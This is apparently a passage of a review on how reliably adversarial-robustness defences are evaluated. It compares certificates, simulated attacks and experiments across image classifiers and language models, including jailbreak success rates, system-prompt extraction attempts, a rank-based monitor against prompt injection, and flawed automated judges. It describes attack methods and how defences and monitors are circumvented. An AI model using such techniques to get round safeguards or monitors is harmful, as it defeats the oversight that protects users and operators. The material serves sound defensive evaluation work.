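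They replace it with the weaker assumption that the suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable*, meaning that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε on copies in which at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. In their example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters per copy. At least six of these fall in the suffix in 97.8% of copies. With k = 6 and ε = 5%, α is at least 0.978 × 0.95 = 0.93, and ten copies block the attack with a probability above 99.99%.

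This depends almost entirely on ε. If ε is 50% instead, the same calculation guarantees only a 60% chance of blocking the attack, and if ε is 80%, only a 3% chance. No theorem about the language model limits ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from the success rates of two known attack methods.

An average success rate is also a poor estimate of the worst attack's success rate. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, or that one suffix in twenty always survives. In the second case, an attacker would use that suffix, and ε for it would be 100%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's fitted curve for Llama 2 starts at only about 31% when no characters are changed, so the average includes many attacks that would have failed anyway.

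They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues' results on twelve other defences are a good reason to doubt that a low success rate for known attacks will last. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM would look for wording that still works despite random typing errors, and an ordinary, persuasive sentence may well work.

SmoothLLM's certificate covers only attacks that are fragile in the way the defence requires. The proof is correct for those attacks, but an evaluator cannot check whether the next attack will be one of them. Randomised smoothing for images needs no such assumption about attacks within its radius.

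### The dispute over what certificates are worth

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They mainly argue that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but doesn't show whether somebody has already altered the input. Mangal and colleagues seem to prove the opposite, that an input that passes run-time certification is not an adversarial example.

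The two results are compatible. Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker can't move an input further than the certified radius, and they count an input as adversarial only if its label differs from the original's. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label is stable within that radius, but they point out that it may still be wrong, and they doubt that real attackers stay within the radius. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack shows that this doubt is justified for images.

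Their other main argument is that the word "guarantee" is likely to make product owners overconfident and lead them to neglect other protections, and they warn of "security theater". They consider the objection that some protection is better than none, and reply that overconfidence could outweigh the benefit. This is plausible, but their evidence comes mostly from research on privacy, and they call for studies of how users understand certificates.

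Mangal and colleagues argue that certificates end the cycle of attacks and repairs, at least within the stated set. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they chose, while no future attack can overturn a correct certificate. Mangal and colleagues also cite a proof that, if inputs with different labels are far enough apart, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify. But the proof doesn't show how to train a network to compute that function, and Mangal and colleagues admit that few companies use certified defences.

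Until somebody finds such a network, a product's owner usually has to give up some accuracy on unaltered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that this trade-off is worthwhile for stop signs. Whether it is worthwhile depends largely on how many inputs attackers alter.

Suppose an ordinary classifier is right on 99% of unaltered inputs and never right under attack, while a certified one is right on 95% of unaltered inputs and has a certified accuracy of 80%. If attackers alter a fraction *a* of the inputs, the ordinary classifier's overall accuracy is 99% · (1 − *a*), and the certified one's is at least 95% · (1 − *a*) + 80% · *a*. If all mistakes are equally bad, the certified classifier is sure to do better when attackers alter more than one input in 21, or about 4.8%.

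Attackers probably alter far fewer road signs than that, so the certified classifier would be worth having only if mistakes under attack did much more harm than ordinary ones. Spammers alter most of their messages, so the case for certifying a spam filter is much stronger. But the 80% holds only if the attackers stay inside the perturbation set. If they can easily leave it, the owner may have given up four points of accuracy for no benefit.

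## How reliable the three approaches are, compared

Here, the *reliability* of a verdict on a defence is the chance that the verdict would still hold under a better test. A better test keeps the same threat model but uses a stronger attack, a more precise verifier, more skilled people or more careful scoring. Reliability describes a verdict rather than a method because the same test can support both a cautious verdict and a bold one.

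For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tests a fast form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Accuracy was 51.31% under PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The PGD figure was therefore too high as an estimate of robust accuracy, but it remains a valid upper bound whatever the results of later attacks.

*Relevance* is a separate matter of how much the owner can learn from a verdict, if it is true, about harm in use. A certificate against changes of 1/255 per pixel may never be disproved, but a car maker can't use it to judge the threat from stickers. Wang and colleagues' road tests were far more relevant to drivers, but one improved sticker could overturn their result.

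### Which way each approach errs

Analytical evaluation usually underestimates a defence's robustness, because it fails to certify some robust inputs. The dangerous error is a false certificate, caused by a bug or by rounding. A single misclassified input inside the perturbation set is enough to disprove a certificate.

Readers can notice a faulty proof if certified accuracy exceeds accuracy under attack, but this check on the totals misses small faults. In the example from the first section, the verifier certified 500 of 1,000 images, and 650 were still correctly classified after the attacks. If the attacks had broken ten of the 500 certified images, ten certificates would be false, but the totals would still be 50% and 65%. Comparing the results image by image would expose the fault.

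Simulated attacks usually overestimate how strong a defence is, because a weak search misses harmful inputs. Sometimes this can be shown within hours. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an attack on a defence accepted at a leading security conference. The attack took two and a half hours from first inspecting the code to the final break, which the paper calls fairly typical.

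A better attack doesn't always change the results much, though. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts to suit each defence, and compared it with AutoAttack on 24 defences. The program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples for ten of them, but the two attacks were about equally strong against the other 14.

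*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several signs of a failed search that a reader can look for in published results.

- An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
- Random guessing finds harmful inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
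- Allowing much larger changes hardly increases the success rate.

Each of these suggests that the gradient attack got stuck and that the reported accuracy is too high. A paper that shows none of them may still contain a bad evaluation, since Athalye and colleagues don't claim the list is complete.

Experiments can overstate security if the attackers are weak, and overstate danger if the attackers know more than real ones would. A single successful attack overturns a finding that nobody broke the defence, and such a finding is suspect if the same people never broke an undefended version.

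In both simulations and experiments, a finding that an attack succeeded is much harder to overturn than a finding that it failed, because anyone can rerun the altered input and check that it lies within the threat model. The main exception is an attack on a language model, where the evaluator may have misjudged the output.

### Why the record of broken defences gives no failure rate

Evaluators have broken many published defences, but no study quite allows us to calculate a failure rate for simulation. Athalye and colleagues came closest. They examined all nine defences accepted at one conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the model and had no proof. They circumvented six completely and one partly. The two they did not circumvent both used forms of adversarial training.

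This count is nearly complete, so Athalye and colleagues can't be accused of picking easy targets. But it covers one conference in one year, when far fewer developers used adaptive attacks than do now. They also left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed to resist only attackers without inside access, and included a paper that proposed a way of detecting attacks rather than a defence as such.

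"Circumvented" covers a wide range of results. The six complete breaks left accuracy between 0% and 9%, while the partial one left it at 55%. Later accounts can omit this distinction. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), for example, reports that Athalye and colleagues circumvented all seven defences, without mentioning that one break was partial.

The other studies selected defences differently and asked different questions.

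| Study | How they chose the defences | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | All that met their criteria at one conference | Attacks that defeated the developer's claim, fully or partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | One for each idea, from three conferences | Attacks that pushed accuracy well below the published figure |
| Nasr and colleagues | A range of techniques for language models | The attack success rate under each developer's own procedure |

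Tramèr and colleagues chose one defence per idea, which suits their purpose of teaching people how to attack defences. But their sample is a poor basis for estimating how often defences fail, because an idea that appears in fifty papers counts as much as one that appears in a single paper. They also warn that their results do not show that the underlying techniques lack merit.

The break rate also depends on the attacker. The figures given earlier from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), 75% for exercises and 21% for real defences, come from different AI agents. The agent that broke 75% of the exercises broke only 13% of the real defences, and the agent that broke 21% of the real defences broke only 54% of the exercises. Both 13% and 21% understate the share of real defences that fail, because a better attacker would break more.

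Publication distorts the record further, and can do so even if everyone is honest. Suppose developers try 100 ideas, of which ten work. Their own test passes all ten and also wrongly passes 18 of the 90 that don't work, so they publish 28 defences. Attackers later break the 18 that don't work, which is 64% of those published. This break rate makes the developers' test look worse than it is. The test rejected 80% of the bad ideas, and the break rate is high mainly because so few of the ideas worked.

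If the attackers publish all 18 breaks but only two of their ten failed attempts, because failed attacks make less interesting papers, the published record shows 18 breaks in 20 attempts, or 90%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so correcting for either effect is impossible. Nasr and colleagues also cite broken defences against poisoning and several other kinds of attack, but readers can't tell from a list of breaks how many defences held.

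The evidence supports some conclusions even without a common percentage for comparing the three approaches. Surviving an attack by its own developer is weak evidence that a defence works, and adversarial training deserves more trust than most alternatives. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes adversarial training as empirically robust in 2026, although it says the method scales poorly and doesn't carry over to other threat models.

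We can't tell from the published record how much more reliable certificates are than simulations. Evaluators looking for weak attacks mostly left out certified defences, and those who found false certificates often built networks specifically to produce them. Regardless of how many failures have been counted, a correct proof deserves more trust because it covers every attack in the set.

### A worked bracket

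Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack if all three concern the same model, inputs, norm and radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports both figures for five networks trained with its method, AD-CERT. All the radii are in the ℓ∞ norm, and the attack is AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
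|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 |

In the third row, the network correctly labels 7,921 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without an attack. AutoAttack makes the network mislabel 1,082 of these, leaving 6,839. The verifier certifies 6,508 of those. AutoAttack found no harmful change to the other 331 images, but the verifier could not prove that none exists. Robust accuracy on this test set is therefore between 65.08% and 68.39%.

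The gap reflects how much is unknown about the network, not how weak it is. The verifier also searches for counterexamples, so it may have found harmful versions of some of the 331 images. Counting them would lower the upper figure.

A narrow gap means that the evaluator knows almost exactly how robust a network is on the tested images, even if the network isn't robust. At 8/255 the gap is under one point, and the network fails on more than 63% of the images. The gap doesn't account for sampling error, so on new images of the same kind each figure could easily differ by about 0.9 points in either direction, which is more than the gap at 8/255.

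### Figures that do not form a bracket

AD-CERT trains each network with the help of a "teacher", a network of the same design that has had adversarial training but no certified training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher's accuracy under attack is 72.41%. Its certified accuracy is close to zero, because the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. (Ten images are few. A network with a certified accuracy of 26% would produce ten failures in a row about 5% of the time.)

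Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bound a network's robust accuracy from below and above only if both were measured on that network. The AD-CERT network's robust accuracy is between 65.08% and 68.39%. The teacher's is at most 72.41% and could be far below 65.08%, because the AD-CERT network's certificate doesn't apply to it. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy (93.98%) is higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack (93.83%), which would be impossible if both figures described the same network.

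The mistake is harder to notice when the numbers are in the right order. In *VanillaBench* (2026), other CIFAR-10 models had accuracies of 27% to 64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Pairing the best of these with AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 35.84% suggests a gap of about 28 points between proof and attack, but the AD-CERT network's own gap is 0.85 points. The larger gap is some evidence of how much accuracy is lost through certified training, but it doesn't measure how tight the certificates are.

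Even for the same model, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may not give lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius with accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of the same numerical radius. The ℓ∞ set is much larger, so the attack may use changes the certificate doesn't cover. Certified accuracy is also calculated over all inputs, while accuracy under attack is calculated only over those the model labelled correctly before the attack.

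The second difference alone can create a large gap. If a detector labels 80 of 100 inputs correctly and 60 of those are still labelled correctly under attack, its accuracy under attack is 60% measured over all inputs but 75% measured over the 80 it first got right. The paper acknowledges both differences and calls its comparison a consistency check, not a proof. It still takes gaps of up to 30 points as a sign that its certificates are conservative because it used only 200 noisy copies. That may be part of the reason, but the mismatched norms and denominators could account for much of the gap. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* also plots ℓ2 certificates against ℓ∞ attacks, but it labels part of the gap a "norm mismatch".

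Proper brackets can show whether the evidence is good enough to rank two models. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares AD-CERT with an earlier method, CC-DIST, using the same teacher and verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's bracket runs from 65.20% certified accuracy to 68.38% accuracy under attack, and CC-DIST's runs from 59.80% to 69.97%. AD-CERT's bracket lies entirely within CC-DIST's, so either network could be the more robust one.

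At 8/255, the brackets are 35.60% to 36.46% for AD-CERT and 34.55% to 35.69% for CC-DIST. They overlap by only 0.09 percentage points, or nine images. If a slightly better attack made the CC-DIST network misclassify ten more images, AD-CERT would be the more robust of the two on this test set, and no future attack could reverse that.

### No leaks in 15,000 attacks

Some evaluations run a long series of attacks against a rule that an engineer could also check by reading the code. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets into the hidden instructions of a language model and had a second model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, saw the replies and used the most successful attempts to write the next ten. One defence was an output filter, an ordinary program that blocks any reply containing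 a piece of the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

How low a leak rate does that establish? If each attack independently had a probability p of success, the probability that n attacks would all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 15,000, the bound is 0.02%. Even a rate this low matters, because an attacker needs only one success. At a rate of 0.02%, a new series of 5,000 independent attacks would have a 63% chance of producing at least one leak.

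The attacks weren't independent either, because the attacker learned from earlier replies. Another defence in the same study repeated the security rules at the start and end of the instructions. It went 276 rounds, or 2,760 attacks, without a critical leak. The formula would then have put the critical leak rate below 0.11% per attack, but the attacker succeeded in round 277. A third defence, which told the model to rank its instructions above the user's, broke in round 247. An attacker who has found a working message can use it again, so an average over earlier failed attacks is a poor guide to what happens next.

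Treating a whole run as one trial makes more sense. Deep and colleagues ran the filter alone three times, with 5,000 attacks per run. If the runs were independent, three runs without a leak give an upper bound of 63% on the probability of a leak in a fourth. This matches the earlier 63% because three runs of 5,000 make 15,000 attacks. They also ran the filter three times together with all the other defences. They report a total of 15,000 attacks for all six runs, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

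Even this bound applies only to new runs by the same attacker. The study didn't test human attackers, stronger models or attacks that build up over several messages, so the bound doesn't cover them.

The scoring is a bigger problem than the statistics. The filter blocks replies that contain exact pieces of the hidden instructions, and the scoring program counts a leak mainly when a reply contains an exact secret or a long enough exact phrase. Because the two checks are nearly the same, a working filter will score almost perfectly whatever the attacker does. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model reworded or encoded, so the scoring program may have missed leaks in some of the 15,000 replies.

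The conclusion that the filter stops exact copies is very reliable, but mainly because of how the program works. Careful code review would support it about as well as another 15,000 attacks. The conclusion that the secrets are safe is unreliable, because rescoring the same replies with a better scorer might overturn it. An independent test is also desirable because most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

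The attacks did provide lasting evidence against the other defences. The attacker was clearly competent, since it extracted the full instructions from the undefended model by the ninth round. It also caused critical leaks in every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, when each was tested alone.

### A proved boundary and a measured defence

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates the proved and measured parts of a defence much more clearly. The system ranks each input by its source, with the operator's instruction highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. A conventional program called the monitor uses these ranks, and not the text's content, to decide which task to perform and whether to allow an outside action, such as sending an email. A language model then removes commands from the less trusted text and writes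 the answer.

The proof concerns the monitor. Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 combinations of ranked inputs up to a certain length and found none in which an untrusted source could change the task or authorise an action. A short mathematical argument extends the result to inputs of any length.

Attackers who adapted to the defence also tried 12 times to trigger an unauthorised action and failed every time. By the formula above, 12 independent failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%, so the attacks add very little to the proof. A better test could still find a mistake in the monitor's code or an input with the wrong rank, because the proof assumes that the operator assigns ranks correctly and that nobody has tampered with the monitor or the software that carries out actions.

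The monitor doesn't control what the answer says, so Shkolnikov measured how often the system resisted instructions hidden in its inputs.

| Test | Attacks resisted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Static attacks, no defence | 27% | Not given |
| Static attacks, with the defence | 94% | 88% to 97% |
| Adaptive attacks, with the defence | 87% | 70% to 95% |

The defence clearly helps against static attacks, but it is much less clear how far adaptation weakened it. The adaptive figure comes from only 30 scenarios, with a budget of ten for each, and the two intervals overlap, so the drop of seven points could be due to chance. The true rate against adaptive attackers could also be as low as 70%, which would be a serious decline. Shkolnikov calls the decline modest, but the sample is too small to establish that.

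The choice of scoring method made a larger difference than the choice of attack. With the defence in place, the static result was 85% when a program searched the answer for a forbidden word, 94% when a language model judged whether the answer had obeyed the attacker, and 98% under a third method that also gave credit for the monitor. The word search counts an answer as a failure even if it only quotes the word while refusing. The third method gives the undefended model 97.6%, so it hardly distinguishes the two systems. The 94% figure is the most sensible, and a second judge and a human rater largely agreed with it.

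Shkolnikov built the defence and also designed the attacks on it. He writes that a defence its own authors couldn't break is "only a floor" and invites others to attack it. A better attacker would probably succeed more often than the 13% of adaptive attacks that got through, so the 87% that failed is closer to an upper limit on the defence's performance.

The proved boundary result is far more reliable than the measured 87%, but the two concern different harms. The successful attacks changed the answer, for example by turning a summary into a haiku, without causing any action. The proof matters most for a product whose main danger is an unauthorised payment, while people who make medical decisions from a product's summaries depend mainly on the measurement.

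### Ranking the approaches by claim

Which of the three approaches is most reliable depends on the claim. A proof is the best evidence that a set contains no successful attack, but certified accuracy alone is a poor way to rank defences. It would put the AD-CERT network far ahead of its teacher, although nobody knows which is more robust. If two defences' brackets don't overlap, they show which is more robust, but most defences have no certificates, so evaluators usually have to rank them by adaptive attacks with equal budgets.

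| Claim | Most reliable | Second | Least reliable | What would overturn the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack exists in this set | Analytical evaluation | Simulation, which shows only that a search failed | Experiment, which usually tries fewer attacks and may not cover the same set | A bug in the verifier, or rounding in the running program |
| This defence beats that one | Simulation, with several adaptive attacks and equal budgets | Experiment, if skilled people put similar effort into both | Analytical evaluation, unless the brackets don't overlap | A new attack that suits one defence better than the other |
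| This product resists these attackers | Experiment, with people of similar skill and enough time | Simulation on a faithful copy | Analytical evaluation, unless it covers the harmful action itself | More skill or time, or a change to the product |

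## What evaluators should report

Most developers publish one headline figure for a defence, measured with attacks and data they chose. Readers can seldom tell from two such figures which defence is better, because the developers may have assumed different threat models, allowed different attack budgets, used different data or counted success differently. Readers can take some of these differences into account, but only if both developers reported them.

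### One name for several measurements

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two jailbreaks on a Llama 2 model. The success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. For GCG, the evaluators generated one response to each harmful request. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 392 and counted the request as a success if the most promising response was harmful. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one drug by how many patients survive two years and another by how many survive three.

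Accuracy under attack also depends on how the evaluator counts inputs that the defence refuses. Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images, and the defence labels 300 correctly, mislabels 300 and refuses 400. Accuracy is 30% if refusals count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. If refusals count as successes, a defence that refuses every input scores 100%.

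The choice of test requests also affects the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such requests may be safe but will still have a high attack success rate.

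Even with identical methods, a small difference may be due to chance. With 100 requests per defence, success rates of 10% and 16% could easily come from two equally good defences. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Nine defences under one attacker

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, made an early attempt to remove these differences. They attacked nine image defences on two datasets, and built nearly all the defences on the same network design. The attacker couldn't see the defence's weights but could query it and had some of its training images.

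1. The attacker sends the training images to the defence and records the labels it returns.
2. The attacker trains a copy of the defence on those labels.
3. Six standard methods compute harmful images for the copy.
4. The attacker submits these images to the defence.

Mahmood and colleagues repeated this with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images, so a reader can see how much each defence depends on the attacker's lack of data. They scored a defence by

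A = D − V

where D is the share of attacked images that the defence handles correctly and V is the share that an undefended network handles correctly. Seven of the nine defences improved on the undefended network by less than 25 points.

Subtracting V is a good idea, because an attack that also fails on the undefended network is no evidence for the defence. But the difference alone doesn't show what share of otherwise successful attacks the defence stops. An improvement of ten points means it stops two thirds of them if V is 85%, but only a sixth if V is 40%. Evaluators should therefore publish D and V as well as the difference.

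The score also doesn't penalise a defence for rejecting honest inputs, although two of the nine defences can reject an image as suspicious. Mahmood and colleagues call their attack adaptive because they train the copy on the defence's outputs, but they used the same procedure against all nine. Their study compares the defences fairly against one kind of attacker, but it doesn't show how each would do against an attack designed specifically for it. They say they don't aim to show that any defence is broken.

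### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A reported "1% attack success rate" may therefore describe a defence that most attackers who keep trying will get past.

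The formula can also overestimate the attacker's success, because it assumes that every request has the same chance of working. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 harmful requests, of which one always works and 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each request, the attacker has succeeded with only 1% of them. If each request had a 1% chance per attempt, that figure would be about 63%, and evaluators can't distinguish the two cases from the average alone.

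Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, show how much the success rate of undisguised harmful requests varies between language models. They sent 100 such requests to several models, repeating each one, and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked.

| Queries per request | Vicuna | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 8% | 6% |
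| 80 | 98% | 11% | 9% |

On Vicuna, an old model with weak safety training, asking again raises the rate from 58% to 98%. The other two models hardly change, probably because they refuse most of these requests every time. Extrapolating from the first row would also have been inaccurate. If all requests had been equally likely to work on Vicuna, the rate would have risen from 58% after five queries to 93% after 15, but the measured figure is 83%.

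Evaluators should measure success at several query budgets instead of leaving readers to calculate it. They should also give the plain request as many queries as the attack. Luo and Han tested three attacks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. With five queries on GPT-4o, all three succeeded in 0% of cases, while the plain requests succeeded in 7%. Chouldechova and colleagues got harmful responses to 83% of plain requests on a small Llama 2 model by asking 50 times with very random word choice. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, although a different judge scored it.

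Luo and Han deal with unequal budgets by capping the number of queries for each group of similar attacks. An attack with several variants has to divide the queries among them, so it gets no advantage from having more variants.

### How the judge changes the ranking

Evaluators usually have a program or another language model decide whether a response is harmful. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent the same 250 attacks to seven small, older models and scored the responses in more than one way.

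| Model | Content judge, harmful or partly harmful | Content judge, harmful only | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Llama 3.1 is the most vulnerable model according to the rule-based judge and the safest if only fully harmful responses count as successes. The rule-based judge counts a response as a success unless it is very short or contains a phrase from a list of refusals. Much of the contradiction arises because the list used straight apostrophes and didn't match refusals written with curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 "successes" against Llama 3.1 were such refusals, and correcting them reduces the attack success rate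 from 40.8% to 21.2%.

The content judge isn't a safe standard either. It is a language model, Phi-4 14B, which is one of the seven models tested, so it also graded its own answers. It was given only the first 500 characters of each response, and nobody has yet validated it against human labels. Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful responses after seeing the judge's results, and they concede that the ranking depends on the judge. The safest conclusion is that Mistral 7B is among the most vulnerable of the seven, because it is at or near the top in every column.

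A judge can reverse a ranking even if it is equally accurate on both systems. Let s be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

t · s + f · (1 − s)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems. On the first, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. An evaluator who has estimated the share of successes the judge recognises (t) and the share of failures it wrongly counts (f) for each system can estimate the true success rate as s = (measured rate − f)/(t − f). This is why Chouldechova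 and colleagues want evaluators to report a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

The errors can be very large. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of 6,642 responses that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had classed as harmful. Human raters found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) Four other judges, tested on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. These results overstate how often judges err in general, because the audit excluded all responses that StrongREJECT had classed as safe, including obvious refusals. But an attack success rate is calculated from the responses a judge flags as harmful, so false positives inflate it directly.

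Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's false positives. One attack in the audit makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then after 100 attempts the attack will seem to have succeeded on about 63% of requests, even if the model never produced anything harmful.

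### False alarms when attacks are rare

Many defences are detectors that block suspicious inputs. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, and one request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests then include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 requests, producing 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are for actual attacks.

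The same detector looks excellent on a typical test set. If half of the test inputs are attacks, 99% of its alarms are real. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because attacks are much rarer in use. If d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and b the share of requests that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

An evaluator can't know b for every customer, but a customer can put in their own value if the evaluator reports d and f.

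For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low takes at least 30,000 honest requests without a false alarm, by the bound for zero successes given earlier. Evaluators often use far fewer. Niloy and Rahaman tried three defences on ten harmless prompts and saw no false alarms, which is compatible with a rate of up to 26%. They didn't measure false alarms for the defence that stopped the most attacks, a reminder in the model's instructions to refuse harmful requests.

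### A reporting table

The table lists what a reader needs in order to compare one defence with another, or to repeat the test.

| Applies to | What to report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Every evaluation | Threat model, with the norm and radius if there is one | Two figures for different attackers don't rank the defences. |
| Every evaluation | Exact system version, including instructions, settings and tools | The developer may change the product and keep its name. |
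| Every evaluation | Test data and how the evaluator chose them | Easy or harmless cases change the result without any change in the defence. |
| Every evaluation | Definition of success, and the judge's error rates for each system | A judge can make one system look safer than an equally vulnerable one. |
| Every evaluation | Performance without an attack | A defence can stop attacks by making the product useless. |
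| Every evaluation | False-positive rate and the treatment of refusals | Users have to deal with the false alarms, and refusals can count for or against a defence. |
| Every evaluation | Added delay, computation and money | Randomised smoothing may need thousands of network runs for one image. |
| Every evaluation | Sample size, unit counted and confidence interval | A difference of a few points may be chance, and a rate per attempt is not a rate per target. |
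| Proof | Certified property and the set it covers | A stable label may be a wrong label. |
| Proof | Every assumption, with the evidence for it | SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on a quantity that nobody has proved. |
| Proof | Arithmetic and hardware of the deployed program | Rounding can make a certificate false. |
| Proof | Verifier, version and settings | A later user has to know whether a newly found bug affects the result. |
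| Proof | Timeouts and abstentions, counted separately from counterexamples | An input that timed out may be robust. |
| Simulation | Adaptive attacks tried, including those that failed | A reader can see which ideas nobody has tried. |
| Simulation | Success at several budgets | A curve that is still rising shows that the test ended too early. |
| Simulation | Step size, number of steps, restarts and how the evaluator chose them | A badly tuned attack makes any defence look good. |
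| Simulation | Evidence that the attack was strong enough | A failed attack means little if it also fails on an undefended model. |
| Experiment | Recruitment and incentives | People put their effort where the prizes are. |
| Experiment | What the attackers knew | Extra information can make an attack much easier than it would be in practice. |
| Experiment | Hours worked, and by how many skilled people | A large number of registrations may hide very little work. |
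| Experiment | Physical conditions, such as speed, distance and light | Driving slowly past a sign gives the car more chances to detect it. |
| Experiment | Every trial, including failed and abandoned ones | Without the failures, nobody can calculate a rate. |

Few evaluators could fill in every row, and a result with missing rows can still be useful. A single working attack refutes a claim of robustness, even if the attacker reports only the attack and the system it worked on. The rows matter most when an evaluator claims that a defence withstood attack, or did so better than another defence.

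An evaluator with room for only a few rows should first report the threat model, the budget and the definition of success. Readers can't work out how many times the attacker tried if the number is missing, whereas they can often estimate a missing confidence interval from the sample size.

### What existing guidance asks for

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known checklist for testing defences with attacks. It recommends that developers state a precise threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, test the whole defence with adaptive attacks, report accuracy on unaltered inputs, and release the code and trained model. For a defence that can reject inputs, it suggests plotting detections against false alarms at every threshold.

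Several items check the attack itself. Doubling the number of steps shouldn't increase the success rate. If it does, the attack was stopped too early. The evaluator should also plot the success rate against the size of the permitted change, and extend the plot until every attack succeeds.

They also ask evaluators to combine results across attacks, counting the defence as broken on an input if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another breaks images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but an attacker can use whichever one works on a given image, so accuracy under attack is 30%.

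When developers compare a new defence with an old one, Carlini and colleagues expect them to use the old defence's latest result. If its developer claimed 99% and somebody later reduced that to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%.

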